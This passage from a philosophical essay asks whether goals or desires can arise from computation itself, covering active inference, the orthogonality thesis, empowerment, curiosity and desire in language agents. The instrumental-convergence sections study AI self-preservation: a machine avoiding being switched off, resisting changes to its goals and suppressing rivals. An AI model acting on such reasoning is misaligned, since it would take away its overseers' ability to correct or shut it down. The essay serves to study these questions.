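$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_o Q(o\mid\pi)\,\ln\frac{Q(o\mid\pi)}{C(o)}}_{\text{risk}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_s Q(s\mid\pi)\,H[Q(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

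Here π is a plan, o is something the agent might observe, and s is a state of the world that it cannot observe directly. If the agent follows the plan, Q(o | π) is the probability of observing o, and Q(s | π) is the probability of the state s. C(o) is a separate set of probabilities that represents the observations the agent prefers.

Risk is the distance between what the agent predicts it will observe and what it prefers to observe. It is zero when the predicted and preferred probabilities are the same. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state of the world. The entropy H measures this uncertainty. It is zero for a clear view and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a sensor that reports one of two results with equal probability.

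We can return to the door, where action A leaves it open with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.3. Suppose two agents agree about this and can both see the door clearly, so ambiguity is zero. The first prefers to see an open door, with C(open) = 0.9 and C(shut) = 0.1. For action A, its risk is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.04$$

For B the same sum gives 1.03, so the agent picks A. The second agent has the opposite preference, with C(open) = 0.1. Its risk is 1.36 for A and 0.15 for B, so it picks B. As in the earlier example, the agents differ only in their preferences, and neither their shared model of the world nor their rule for choosing determines C.

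The ambiguity term can change the choice. Suppose action A also puts out the light, so that the first agent's sensor reports "open" or "shut" at random. The risk of A rises to 0.51 and its ambiguity to 0.69, for a total of 1.20, while B still totals 1.03. The agent wants to see an open door, but it now picks B, which will probably shut the door, because B lets it see the result. This pull towards clear evidence does not depend on C, so it is the theory's best candidate for a motive that comes from prediction alone. Whether this kind of curiosity could grow into goals remains an open question.

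In practice, the two terms work together, and an agent's preferences can determine whether it looks for information at all. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese, the other gives an electric shock, and the agent can't leave an arm once it has entered. It can first visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. An agent that prefers cheese goes to the cue and then to the cheese, even though it plans only one step ahead, because the cue is informative. An agent that prefers to see the same thing twice in a row skips the cue and goes straight into an arm, where it gets the repetition it prefers, whether of cheese or shocks.

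Wilson and colleagues call the preferences in such a model "desire-like" and keep them separate from its beliefs. They encode preferences as the logarithms of probabilities, which translate easily into utilities. The first agent at the door gives an open door a utility of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and a shut door a utility of ln 0.1, or −2.30. Conversely, we can turn any utility function over a finite list of outcomes into a set of C values by raising *e* to the power of each utility and scaling the results to add up to 1.

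Active inference still differs from expected utility theory in how it combines preferences with beliefs, but it too has to start with preferences. Risk is lowest when predictions *match* preferences, so with C(open) = 0.9 the first agent would choose a 0.8 chance of an open door over a certainty, which has a risk of 0.11. It would prefer the certainty if C(open) were 0.999. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar point about where free energy reaches its minimum. An agent without preferences has only an accurate fit between its model and the world at that minimum, while an agent with preferences also reaches outcomes that it values.

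### A desire under another name?

Friston and Clark can reply that C is still a set of probabilities, so a preference is a prediction after all. On this view, a prediction works as a goal because of its "precision", meaning how much weight the brain gives it compared with evidence from the senses. The brain revises a prediction that has low precision, but keeps one that has high precision and moves the body to fulfil it. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, while others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. A hunger striker shows that even a prediction about food can lose its priority. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call the predictions with priority "first priors".

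Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum, so giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. Suppose your hand is 40 centimetres from a mug and your brain predicts that it is already holding the mug. In a simplified version of the theory, if the prediction gets nine-tenths of the weight, your brain estimates that your hand is 4 centimetres from the mug. The prediction is strong enough to move your arm, but it makes you badly wrong about where your arm is. If the prediction gets a tenth of the weight, the estimate is 36 centimetres, which is nearly right, but your brain will tend to revise the prediction instead of moving your arm. Yet people can want the mug while knowing where their hand is. They watch their hand as it moves and correct its path if something knocks it off course.

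Addiction is also hard for the single-state view to explain. Yon and colleagues note that people can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. They suggest that a model could keep predictions about the world separate from predictions about its own future actions, and that these might function as beliefs and desires. But they add that this would weaken the theory's claim to explain everything with one kind of state.

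In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either fail to fit the evidence or require more computation than is feasible. He thinks the free-energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as an idealised model that is not literally true of brains. In a later reply to Sun and Firestone, Klein adds that a theory can predict the right behaviour and still be wrong about what produces it. Brains have limited space, speed and energy, and the number of predictions needed to cover everything a person might want could exceed those limits.

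A high-precision prediction is a desire by Michael Smith's test for direction of fit, since it persists against the evidence and moves the animal to act. Defenders of active inference could accept this, and it would still be a surprising discovery if beliefs and desires turned out to be the same kind of state with different weights. Beliefs and desires would still differ, just as steam and ice differ though both are water.

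But this kind of reduction gives little support to the sufficiency claim, which needs goals to come from computing *well*. If computing well means predicting accurately, a starving animal that goes on predicting a full stomach is computing badly. A better forecaster would look at the evidence and give up the prediction, and with it the motive to find food. The prediction is accurate in the long run, because it makes animals go and eat, but many predictions come true if an agent holds to them firmly enough. Natural selection removes some of these, since animals that firmly predict starvation leave few descendants. It doesn't remove either of the two agents at the door in this way, since both may last as long as their batteries do. If each has enough control over the door, each will make its own prediction come true, one by opening the door and the other by shutting it, and neither will have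 made an error that better forecasting could correct.

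## Can goals arise from intelligence itself?

Accurate prediction doesn't settle whether an agent should want a door open or shut. But an intelligent system also plans, learns and works out what it will need later, and some philosophers and AI researchers think that doing all this well produces goals, or at least favours some goals over others. Much of the debate starts from a thesis that seems to rule this out.

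### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

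Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to become unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people by themselves. A strong enough standing desire might override those beliefs, or a very intelligent machine might never form them.

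In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The weak form is that some possible agent does the same planning without being paid, because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that such an agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own workings, so wanting paperclips would not make it worse than us at getting them.

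Denying even the weak form of the thesis requires a strong claim. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, points out that an opponent must name a goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a rich society spent a million years trying to build a machine with that goal.

None of this makes strange goals likely. Yudkowsky describes the orthogonality thesis as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs, and Bostrom notes that it might still be hard in practice to give a machine a chosen goal. The methods companies use might produce only a narrow range of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the modest claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

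The orthogonality thesis does not by itself refute the claim that computation is sufficient for a will, because a will could have any aim. Perhaps every very intelligent system must have some final goal, even though its intelligence doesn't determine which one. But then something else must determine the goal, such as a designer, a training process or an accident. A defender of the claim also still has to explain why a system that computes well must have any final goals at all.

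### Goals that serve other goals

Intelligence produces goals that serve as means to a goal the agent already has. A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will calculate more if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Faster processors and more electricity would also help. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek some of the same means. The means he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

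An intelligent agent would tend to keep its current goals, because it uses them to judge any proposed change to them. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes killing and can foresee that the pill would lead him to kill. In the same way, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if it rewrote itself to care about people, so it would leave its goal alone.

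Bostrom lists exceptions here too. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect that goal, because nobody will make deals with it otherwise. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, even though they don't feel that love yet.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. A robot that is certain to finish its work on one battery would then have no reason to fetch a second. Bostrom thinks such certainty is rare. For example, a machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking its count forever, because each check slightly raises the probability that there are 32.

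However we define promotion, the pi machine's interest in electricity depends on its interest in pi. As Hume would have expected, learning about power stations only redirects its existing desire for digits. A system with no final goal would have no reason to seek electricity, however well it understood power stations.

### The will-to-think

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would have certain basic drives, including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. In a passage that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the British philosopher Nick Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land argues that nature has only ever produced a final value by exaggerating something that began as a means. He sees intelligence as the means that improves all other means, and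 more intelligence as the only aim a thinking being can consistently hold. He calls this orientation the "will-to-think".

Pollack finds Land's history of values plausible, but replies that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, such as loving his neighbour. The history also suggests that there can be a variety of ends. Natural selection favoured parental care and a taste for sugar, and people now value both children and sweet food for their own sake. If means can become ends, there seems to be no reason why only one of them should last.

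Land has a better argument, which starts by changing Gandhi's pill. The new pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. If he refuses the pill, he trusts his present values more than he trusts better thinking. Land also holds that nobody can think about whether to obey the will-to-think without already obeying it, so the only consistent way to refuse to obey it is not to think about the question.

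Jessica Taylor, who used to work on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this argument in *Book review*, her assessment of Land's collected blog posts. She says she would take the pill, because our values were formed without much thought and she thinks values we have thought about are obviously better. But she doesn't think Land has shown that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is impossible.

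The argument also proves less about people than Land supposes. Someone who thinks about the pill relies on thought to answer one question, but that doesn't commit her to wanting as much thought as possible. A shopper can use a calculator to work out that she shouldn't buy a better one. Gandhi could also look for a milder pill, or study ethics for ten years before deciding.

### Selection for intelligence

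Land adds that the important question in practice is who would win. In 2026 a defender of his view turned this into an argument about selection. The defender accepts that a paperclip maximiser is possible, and doesn't predict that intelligent machines will be kind, but argues that the maximiser would probably lose. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new description of the world. That work would use resources, and over a long enough competition the machine might fall behind rivals that valued greater capability for its own sake.

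Yudkowsky had already answered part of Land's argument by pointing out that a machine that wants only paperclips will study electromagnetism if that helps it make them. If we can see that curiosity would be useful to the machine, a more intelligent machine can see it too. Land's defender replies that competition tests whether an agent's motives survive surprises, as well as whether it picks the right tactics. But the paperclip maximiser might win early and then suppress all its rivals. The defender says it would still need more and more intelligence to stay in control. That seems right, but the maximiser could need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake.

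The supposed disadvantage is also hard to assess, because neither "intelligence" nor "paperclip" appears in the equations of physics. A machine devoted to intelligence would have to keep deciding what counted as more of it, which might be harder than recognising a paperclip. Selection also doesn't always favour brains. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

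Even a successful argument from selection would explain the goal by competition rather than intelligence. A machine with no rivals could compute just as well without competition shaping its goals.

### Taylor's intermediate view

Taylor doesn't think goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, because the theory of rational choice doesn't specify an agent's utility function. But she also doubts that an agent consists of beliefs that improve with thought and values that thought doesn't change. She calls her position "obliqueness", because an oblique line is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another.

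One of her reasons is that people express their values in concepts, and learning changes those concepts. Suppose a man wants above all to go on existing, and takes this to mean keeping the same atoms. He then learns from physics that swapping two atoms of the same kind makes no difference. His old goal no longer specifies a clear outcome. He might decide that what matters is the pattern of his body, or the continuity of his memories, or that survival mattered less than he thought. He wants something different because he understands more, and it would be odd to say that he has only changed his beliefs about how to get what he always wanted.

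Taylor also argues that we can't fully separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. For example, suppose Anna and Bea are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Anna thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Bea thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, but attaches half as much utility as Anna does to outcomes in the rain.

| | Anna: rain | Anna: dry | Anna's expected utility | Bea: rain | Bea: dry | Bea's expected utility |
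|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |

Bea's expected utilities are always two-thirds of Anna's, so they will make the same choice, whatever the other numbers are. If both hear the same forecast and update correctly, they will still choose the same thing. We therefore can't tell from choices of this kind whether Bea is more pessimistic about the weather or less bothered by getting wet.

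Taylor regards this as one of her weaker arguments, and it does leave a gap, because two descriptions may fit the same behaviour even when a machine's designer has stored its goals in one file and its beliefs in another. The argument from changing concepts is more persuasive because it applies to that machine too, if the goal file contains a word such as "survive". But the man can't learn from physics which of his new options to prefer. Greater intelligence means he has to choose, and he chooses based on other things he cares about.

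### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that a system can't become good at long, difficult tasks without coming to "want" things. He used the word in a behavioural sense, to mean that the system keeps returning to some target despite obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

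Soares's reason is that the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan. A biologist can't write down beforehand how she will respond to every result of every experiment, and even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game. A system that switched to a new target after each surprise would rarely finish anything, so the systems that succeed will be those that work around obstacles and return to the task. Soares adds that their target needn't be the one their trainers intended, just as humans evolved to want good meals and warm nights rather than as many descendants as possible.

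Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this treats two kinds of wanting as one. Suppose a system is very good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" We could ask it again after every surprise, and its answers would steer us around any number of obstacles to X. But if we asked about Y instead, it would help us get Y just as readily. Language models already pursue a target in this way when a prompt gives them one. Christiano thinks arguments about dangerous AI depend on a stronger kind of wanting, in which the system has preferences that its users did not choose and cannot easily change.

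Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but he explains it differently. A system rewarded in many different situations during training may come to want reward, or something that regularly accompanied it. On this account, the goal comes from training, and the length of the task matters less.

Soares seems right that long tasks require goals, at least in the sense that a thermostat has a goal. But the goal can belong to a larger system. If a manager asks an adviser each morning what to do next, the two may pursue a target for years even if the adviser doesn't care about it. Soares's argument therefore supports a weak version of the sufficiency claim, that competence at long tasks requires a goal somewhere in the system. It doesn't settle whether the part that does the computing wants anything. Experiments on language models' preferences may help answer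 that question for particular systems.

### Reasoning about one's own goals

Several critics think the orthogonality thesis looks plausible only because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, the kind that people have. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence. But a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, conclude that it wasn't, and stop. A machine that exceeded people in almost every intellectual ability could presumably do the same.

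Müller and Cannon consider an opponent who might say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, can but wouldn't, would never revise them, or would revise them and carry on as before. People are a counterexample to each of these suggestions, since they sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, similarly argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself may come to change its final goal. He reserves "full autonomy" for agents that can choose their goals, and says the common view that no rational machine would change its final goal depends on doubtful assumptions about goals and values.

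These arguments show that Bostrom's thesis doesn't cover everything people call intelligence, and Bostrom would agree. He leaves open whether a fully rational agent would have to respond to moral facts, and claims only that an agent could plan superbly without responding to them. The remaining disagreement is about what a reflective machine would use to judge its goals.

As Müller and Cannon note, people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. The sand counter might miss his friends, feel bored, or wish his work helped somebody. A machine whose only goal was to count sand would have no friends to miss. If it considered giving up, it would evaluate that option by how many grains it would then count, and carry on. It could reach this decision through deep reflection, without any error. A machine with several goals, or uncertain ones, has more to reflect on. Its intelligence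 could change the goals its designers gave it, perhaps beyond recognition, by using some to evaluate others.

If some ends are irrational in themselves, as Parfit thought, the sand-counting machine is making a mistake about what to pursue. But like Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, it can still excel at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

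### Options, learning and movement

Some researchers have tried to design agents that don't need a list of goals. They give the agent a quantity it can calculate from its own body and surroundings, then observe what the agent does.

The computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one such quantity, called "empowerment", in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will observe next:

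$$E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Here s is the agent's present state, A is its action and S′ is the next state. I is the mutual information between A and S′, which is the number of bits that the action provides about the next state. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose among its available actions.

If every action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. From an open cell it can reach four others, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of its moves run into walls and leave it in place, so it has only three possible outcomes and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore leave the corner, although no one programmed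 it to avoid corners. Its empowerment against a single wall is still 2 bits, because three moves take it to new cells and the fourth leaves it in place.

The agent must be able to control which future happens, not just have many possible ones. If wind blows it to a random cell whatever it does, its empowerment is zero. Its empowerment is also zero if its battery is flat, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will keep its battery charged. At the door, such an agent would want to stay within reach of the handle, with no preference for whether the door is open or shut.

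Empowerment in effect turns Bostrom's convergent means into a final goal, much as Land thought nature does. The resulting agent collects options but has no reason to use any of them except to get more.

A second proposal is curiosity, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and others have modelled as a reward for learning. The agent is rewarded for progress, meaning the fall in its prediction error from one attempt to the next. If a robot pushes a ball and its error falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0.3, it receives rewards of 0.2 and then 0.1. It gets no reward from watching television static, because its error stays high, or from a blank wall, because its error is low from the start. An agent rewarded for surprise instead would keep watching the static, because nobody can predict the next pattern of dots. Once the robot has mastered the ball, the reward runs out and it looks for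 something else to learn. It can therefore acquire a series of interests, each suited to what it already knows, without a programmer listing them.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) went further and proposed that behaviour aims at occupying as many future paths of actions and states as possible. Their agent maximises this total:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Big(\alpha H(A_t\mid s_t)+\beta H(S_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

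The entropy H measures variety, both in what the agent does and in what happens as a result. The weights α and β respectively set how much each counts, and γ, which is below 1, makes later steps count for less. The formula contains no reward for food or safety, but a dead agent's only possible action is to do nothing, so it adds zero to the total at every later step.

A small example shows how hunger can emerge from this. Let γ be 0.9 and count only variety in actions, so that an agent choosing freely among four moves earns 2 bits per step. If it has energy for five steps and spends them wandering, its total is 2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561), or about 8.2 bits. If it instead walks straight to a permanent supply of food three steps away, it earns nothing on the way, because it has no freedom in how to move, but it can then wander forever. Its total is then 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6 bits,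 so the agent goes to the food.

The agents that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated behaved much this way. On a grid with several rooms, they roamed widely and went for food when they needed it. A simulated mouse teased a cat, running round an obstacle one way and then the other. An agent that had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart swung it through a wide range of angles without letting it fall, while an agent rewarded only for keeping the pole up barely moved. When the total also included variety in a pet's movements, the agent opened a fence to let the pet roam.

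### Is the choice of quantity already a goal?

The common objection is that somebody had to choose empowerment, or learning progress, or the variety of paths, so the designer has still set a goal, only a very general one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves describe occupying paths as the goal of behaviour. They also proved that entropy is the only measure of path occupancy with certain natural properties, such as adding up correctly over time. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this result restricts the form of the quantity but gives no reason to maximise it.

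We can test the objection by reversing the sign, as with the chess program's scores. An agent that minimises empowerment calculates the same logarithms and walks into the corner. An agent that minimises the variety of its paths ignores the food and dies as soon as it can. Neither has miscalculated. So although hunger and play can come from a single formula, the preference for more variety over less does not come from calculating correctly.

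One could reply that evolution set the basic drives of animals, yet nobody concludes from this that a mouse has no goals of its own. This is a good defence of the realisation claim. If one general quantity can lead an agent to find food, escape from cats and let a pet out, a designer may have to add much less than a long list of desires, but the sufficiency claim requires that the designer add nothing.

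Curiosity does better on the reversal test. An agent that minimised learning progress would avoid anything that could teach it something, so its predictions would stay poor. If computing well includes learning to predict an unfamiliar world, this agent would compute badly, which gives a reason based on the quality of the computing to maximise learning progress rather than minimise it. Curiosity may be the closest of these proposals to a motive that arises from intelligence itself.

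Curiosity of this kind is still a modest motive. As Yudkowsky pointed out, a paperclip maximiser can be as inquisitive as its work requires without valuing knowledge for its own sake, and a system that already predicts its surroundings well doesn't need curiosity to keep doing so. The formula also rewards progress on any subject equally, so a system might study the grains of sand on Boracay instead of the people next door if it could learn more, and faster, from the sand.

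## Can desires and choices be the workings of a program?

A computationalist can accept that an agent needs desires but hold that desires are themselves computational states. On this approach, called functionalism, a state is a desire because of what causes it, what it leads to, and how it combines with the system's other states. A corkscrew can be steel or plastic as long as it pulls corks, and in the same way, a state that plays this role would be a desire whether it occurred in a machine or a brain.

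### One sentence, two lists

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of processing sentences in an inner code, the "language of thought". Someone who believes that the door is open has a sentence in this code that means the door is open, and someone who wants it open may have the same sentence. It is a belief in one case and a desire in the other because the mind processes it differently.

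A robot's memory could contain two lists, either of which can hold the sentence DOOR OPEN. The robot's camera controls the first list, so if the door blows shut, DOOR OPEN disappears from it. The planning program treats this list as a description of the robot's present situation. The camera can't change the second list. When DOOR OPEN is on the second list but not the first, the program searches for actions that would put it on the first, such as pushing the door. The first list therefore has the direction of fit of belief and the second has that of desire, though both contain only symbols.

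Hume would be right that the first list alone never moves this robot. But the second list is also part of the program, and the robot uses it by following fixed rules, just as one does in long division. Somebody still has to decide what goes on the second list. The two agents at the door could run programs that differ only in that list, with DOOR OPEN on one robot's and DOOR SHUT on the other's.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a 1987 passage in which Fodor gave three conditions for a psychological theory to count as a theory of beliefs and desires. The states it describes must have meanings that the world can match or fail to match. They must have causal powers. And the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them, for example that people who want a door open, and think pushing will open it, tend to push. The robot clearly meets the second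 condition and roughly meets the third. Whether it meets the first depends on what gives the letters DOOR OPEN their meaning, the question Searle's Chinese Room raised. Fodor thought the right causal connections to doors could be enough.

### What does a state have to do to be a desire?

A functionalist account of desire is incomplete until it specifies what desires do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants tea. She tends to make herself some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it, and judges it a good idea. According to each of the main theories, one of these tendencies, or something underlying them all, makes her state a desire.

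In its simplest form, the most widely held theory of desire is that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This would mean that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. Michael Smith and others therefore define a desire as a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring something about. Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to this definition. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself makes him serve that way, though he doesn't want to. One solution is to require that a desire has the *function* of producing the outcome, as the robot's second list does.

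Other philosophers think that pleasure is essential to desire. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that cannot act but take pleasure in some things and not in others, and argued that they would seem to have desires. If pleasure requires consciousness, then on this theory a program without consciousness would have no desires, however effectively it pursued its goals. But the word "desire" may cover more than one kind of state. Carruthers (2025), in *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire*, distinguishes goals and intentions from desires that resemble emotions. The robot could have goals and intentions without having emotion-like desires.

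Timothy Schroeder draws on neuroscience to argue that the tendencies we associate with desire have a common cause in the brain's dopamine system, which drives learning from reward. Suppose a boy shares his toys, his mother praises him, and his brain strengthens whatever led him to share. On Schroeder's theory, for the boy to want praise is for his brain to use representations of praise to drive this learning. Seeking praise and enjoying it are only the usual effects of wanting it. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, similarly describe desires as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but don't have to.

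Carolyn Morillo argued that activity in the dopamine system simply is pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites contrary evidence that some drugs cause pleasure without acting on this system, and that rats without a working dopamine system still enjoy tastes. This evidence favours Schroeder's account of pleasure over Morillo's, but it doesn't establish that desire is a kind of learning. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he runs together two senses of "reward". In learning theory, a reward is whatever strengthens the behaviour that led to it, while in ordinary use it is something a person has earned or worked for. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) revises the theory by identifying desire with the *expectation* that something will be rewarding, which makes it easier to see how people can want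 to visit a city they have never been to.

According to the reward theory, the robot with two lists has no desires, because it learns nothing from its successes, though it acts as if it had them. A program that learns chess from rewards is a better candidate. But in many such systems, a separate piece of code checks who has won and sends the program a number, and it isn't obvious that the program represents winning. The theory also implies that a paralysed creature that felt nothing could have desires, provided it could represent things and learn from reward in the right way. Many people will find this hard to accept, since we ordinarily think of desires as states that make us do things.

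Only the theories based on pleasure give a reason to doubt that a program could have desires at all, and they do so only if programs can't feel. The other theories differ on which program would be enough for desire.

### Learning what works

Even if the robot's second list contains goals, its programmer might be the only real agent involved. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has proposed a criterion for agency that takes account of this worry. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin counts something as an agent if and only if its sensitivity to "instrumental value" can explain some of its outputs. A system has this sensitivity if it uses information about its goals to change itself in ways that make it more likely to achieve them over several steps.

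A chess player who gives up her queen to force checkmate four moves later has chosen a move for its instrumental value. A program that learned to make such sacrifices by winning and losing games would meet Butlin's criterion, but one that follows a rule its programmer wrote would not, because the programmer's knowledge explains the move. By this standard, the hand-written chess program that compared capturing a knight with moving its king isn't an agent, unless it also learns from its games.

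The criterion also excludes systems that learn only to match inputs with outputs. An image classifier learns to label photographs of cats, but each label is right or wrong on its own and doesn't help the classifier achieve anything later. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, Butlin argued in 2022 that this is why systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents while those trained on labelled examples are not. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) also argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead before they act can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase.

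Butlin's criterion is well suited to the worry about programmers because it concerns where a system's *skill* comes from and allows its goal to come from elsewhere. A program that teaches itself to win at chess is an agent by this criterion, even though a person gave it the goal of winning.

### A party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the standard theories of desire to "language agents", which are language models inside a larger program that gives them memories, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. To decide what a character does next, the program collects its biography, goals, recent observations and most relevant memories, and sends them to a language model. The model describes an action, and the program carries it out in the town and adds it to the character's memory.

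One character, Isabella, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The program then had Isabella invite the other residents, ask them what they would like to do, and use their suggestions, though nobody had written these steps in advance.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the character Isabella has desires on nearly every leading theory of desire. Isabella is disposed to act in ways that would make the party happen, and an observer who didn't know about this goal would struggle to say what the character's conversations had in common. Fodor's conditions fit especially well, because the character's memory contains meaningful English sentences that affect what it does, which makes English its language of thought.

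Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that Isabella may have wellbeing. On one popular theory, a being's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, so if Isabella has desires, a party that nobody attends is bad for Isabella. Some philosophers reply that only conscious beings can have wellbeing. In response, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask us to imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and then to give it one permanent experience of a plain white field. This would make it conscious, but it seems odd that experiencing a white field should make the being's successes start to matter. They conclude that some existing AI systems have a significant probability of having wellbeing.

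A puppet can also behave as if it wants things. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude puppets by adding that a thing has no mental states of its own if someone else's thoughts about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppet waves because the puppeteer decides that it will. For the same reason, a character in a novel has no desires, even if the novelist works out what someone with those desires would do.

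They think that language agents pass this test, since no designer thinks about each thing Isabella does. But the program repeatedly prompts a language model with the question of what Isabella should do next, which is very like the question the novelist asks herself. If the model has thoughts about Isabella, then it seems to be the novelist and Isabella seems to be its character. Isabella passes the test only if the model has no such thoughts. Attributing more of a mind to language models could therefore make it harder to attribute desires to the characters they produce.

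### Does desire need a richer role?

Butlin agrees that Smallville's characters are agents and represent their goals, but denies that this is enough for desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds. The man doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good in having radios on. He is simply in a state that, together with his beliefs about how radios work, makes him turn them on. Most people would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on, at least in the sense that Isabella's designers might say she wants a party.

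According to Sorbonne Université, Butlin thinks two things may be missing. The first is practical reasoning, a process that has gone wrong if it chooses actions that don't serve the agent's goals. Training gives a language model the function of predicting the next word. If the likeliest next words describe Isabella forgetting the party, a model that writes them has predicted correctly, even though it has planned badly. We would have to study models to find out whether they have also acquired the function of planning.

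The second is a history that tends to make an agent's desires fit together. People's desires change as they find out what they enjoy, give up aims that conflict with their other aims, and reflect on what they want. Smallville's characters reflect on their memories but not on their goals, which their designers have fixed.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Chris Heathwood's similar distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that a language agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, rather than through habit or something like a compulsion. But the man with the radios doesn't seem to lack this kind of reasoning. He could plan ahead, buying a ladder to reach a radio on a high shelf, without seeing any more point in turning it on.

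But Butlin's second condition may be too strict. A newborn has had no time to bring its desires into harmony, yet it seems to want milk. Butlin could reply that the baby has a drive rather than a desire, since he argued in a 2017 paper (listed on PhilPeople) that hunger is not a desire. That reply is consistent, but it uses "desire" more narrowly than most people do.

A computationalist can accept either side's view. Butlin's conditions concern how goals affect reasoning and how they change over time, and a program could meet both. If a later version of Smallville let Isabella find that parties were tiring and clashed with opening the café early, and then give them up, Butlin's second objection would no longer apply to it. The dispute is about which program would be enough and whether anyone has built it. Experiments on language models bear on the second question. Philosophers who think that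 an agent must really care about something may reject the whole approach.

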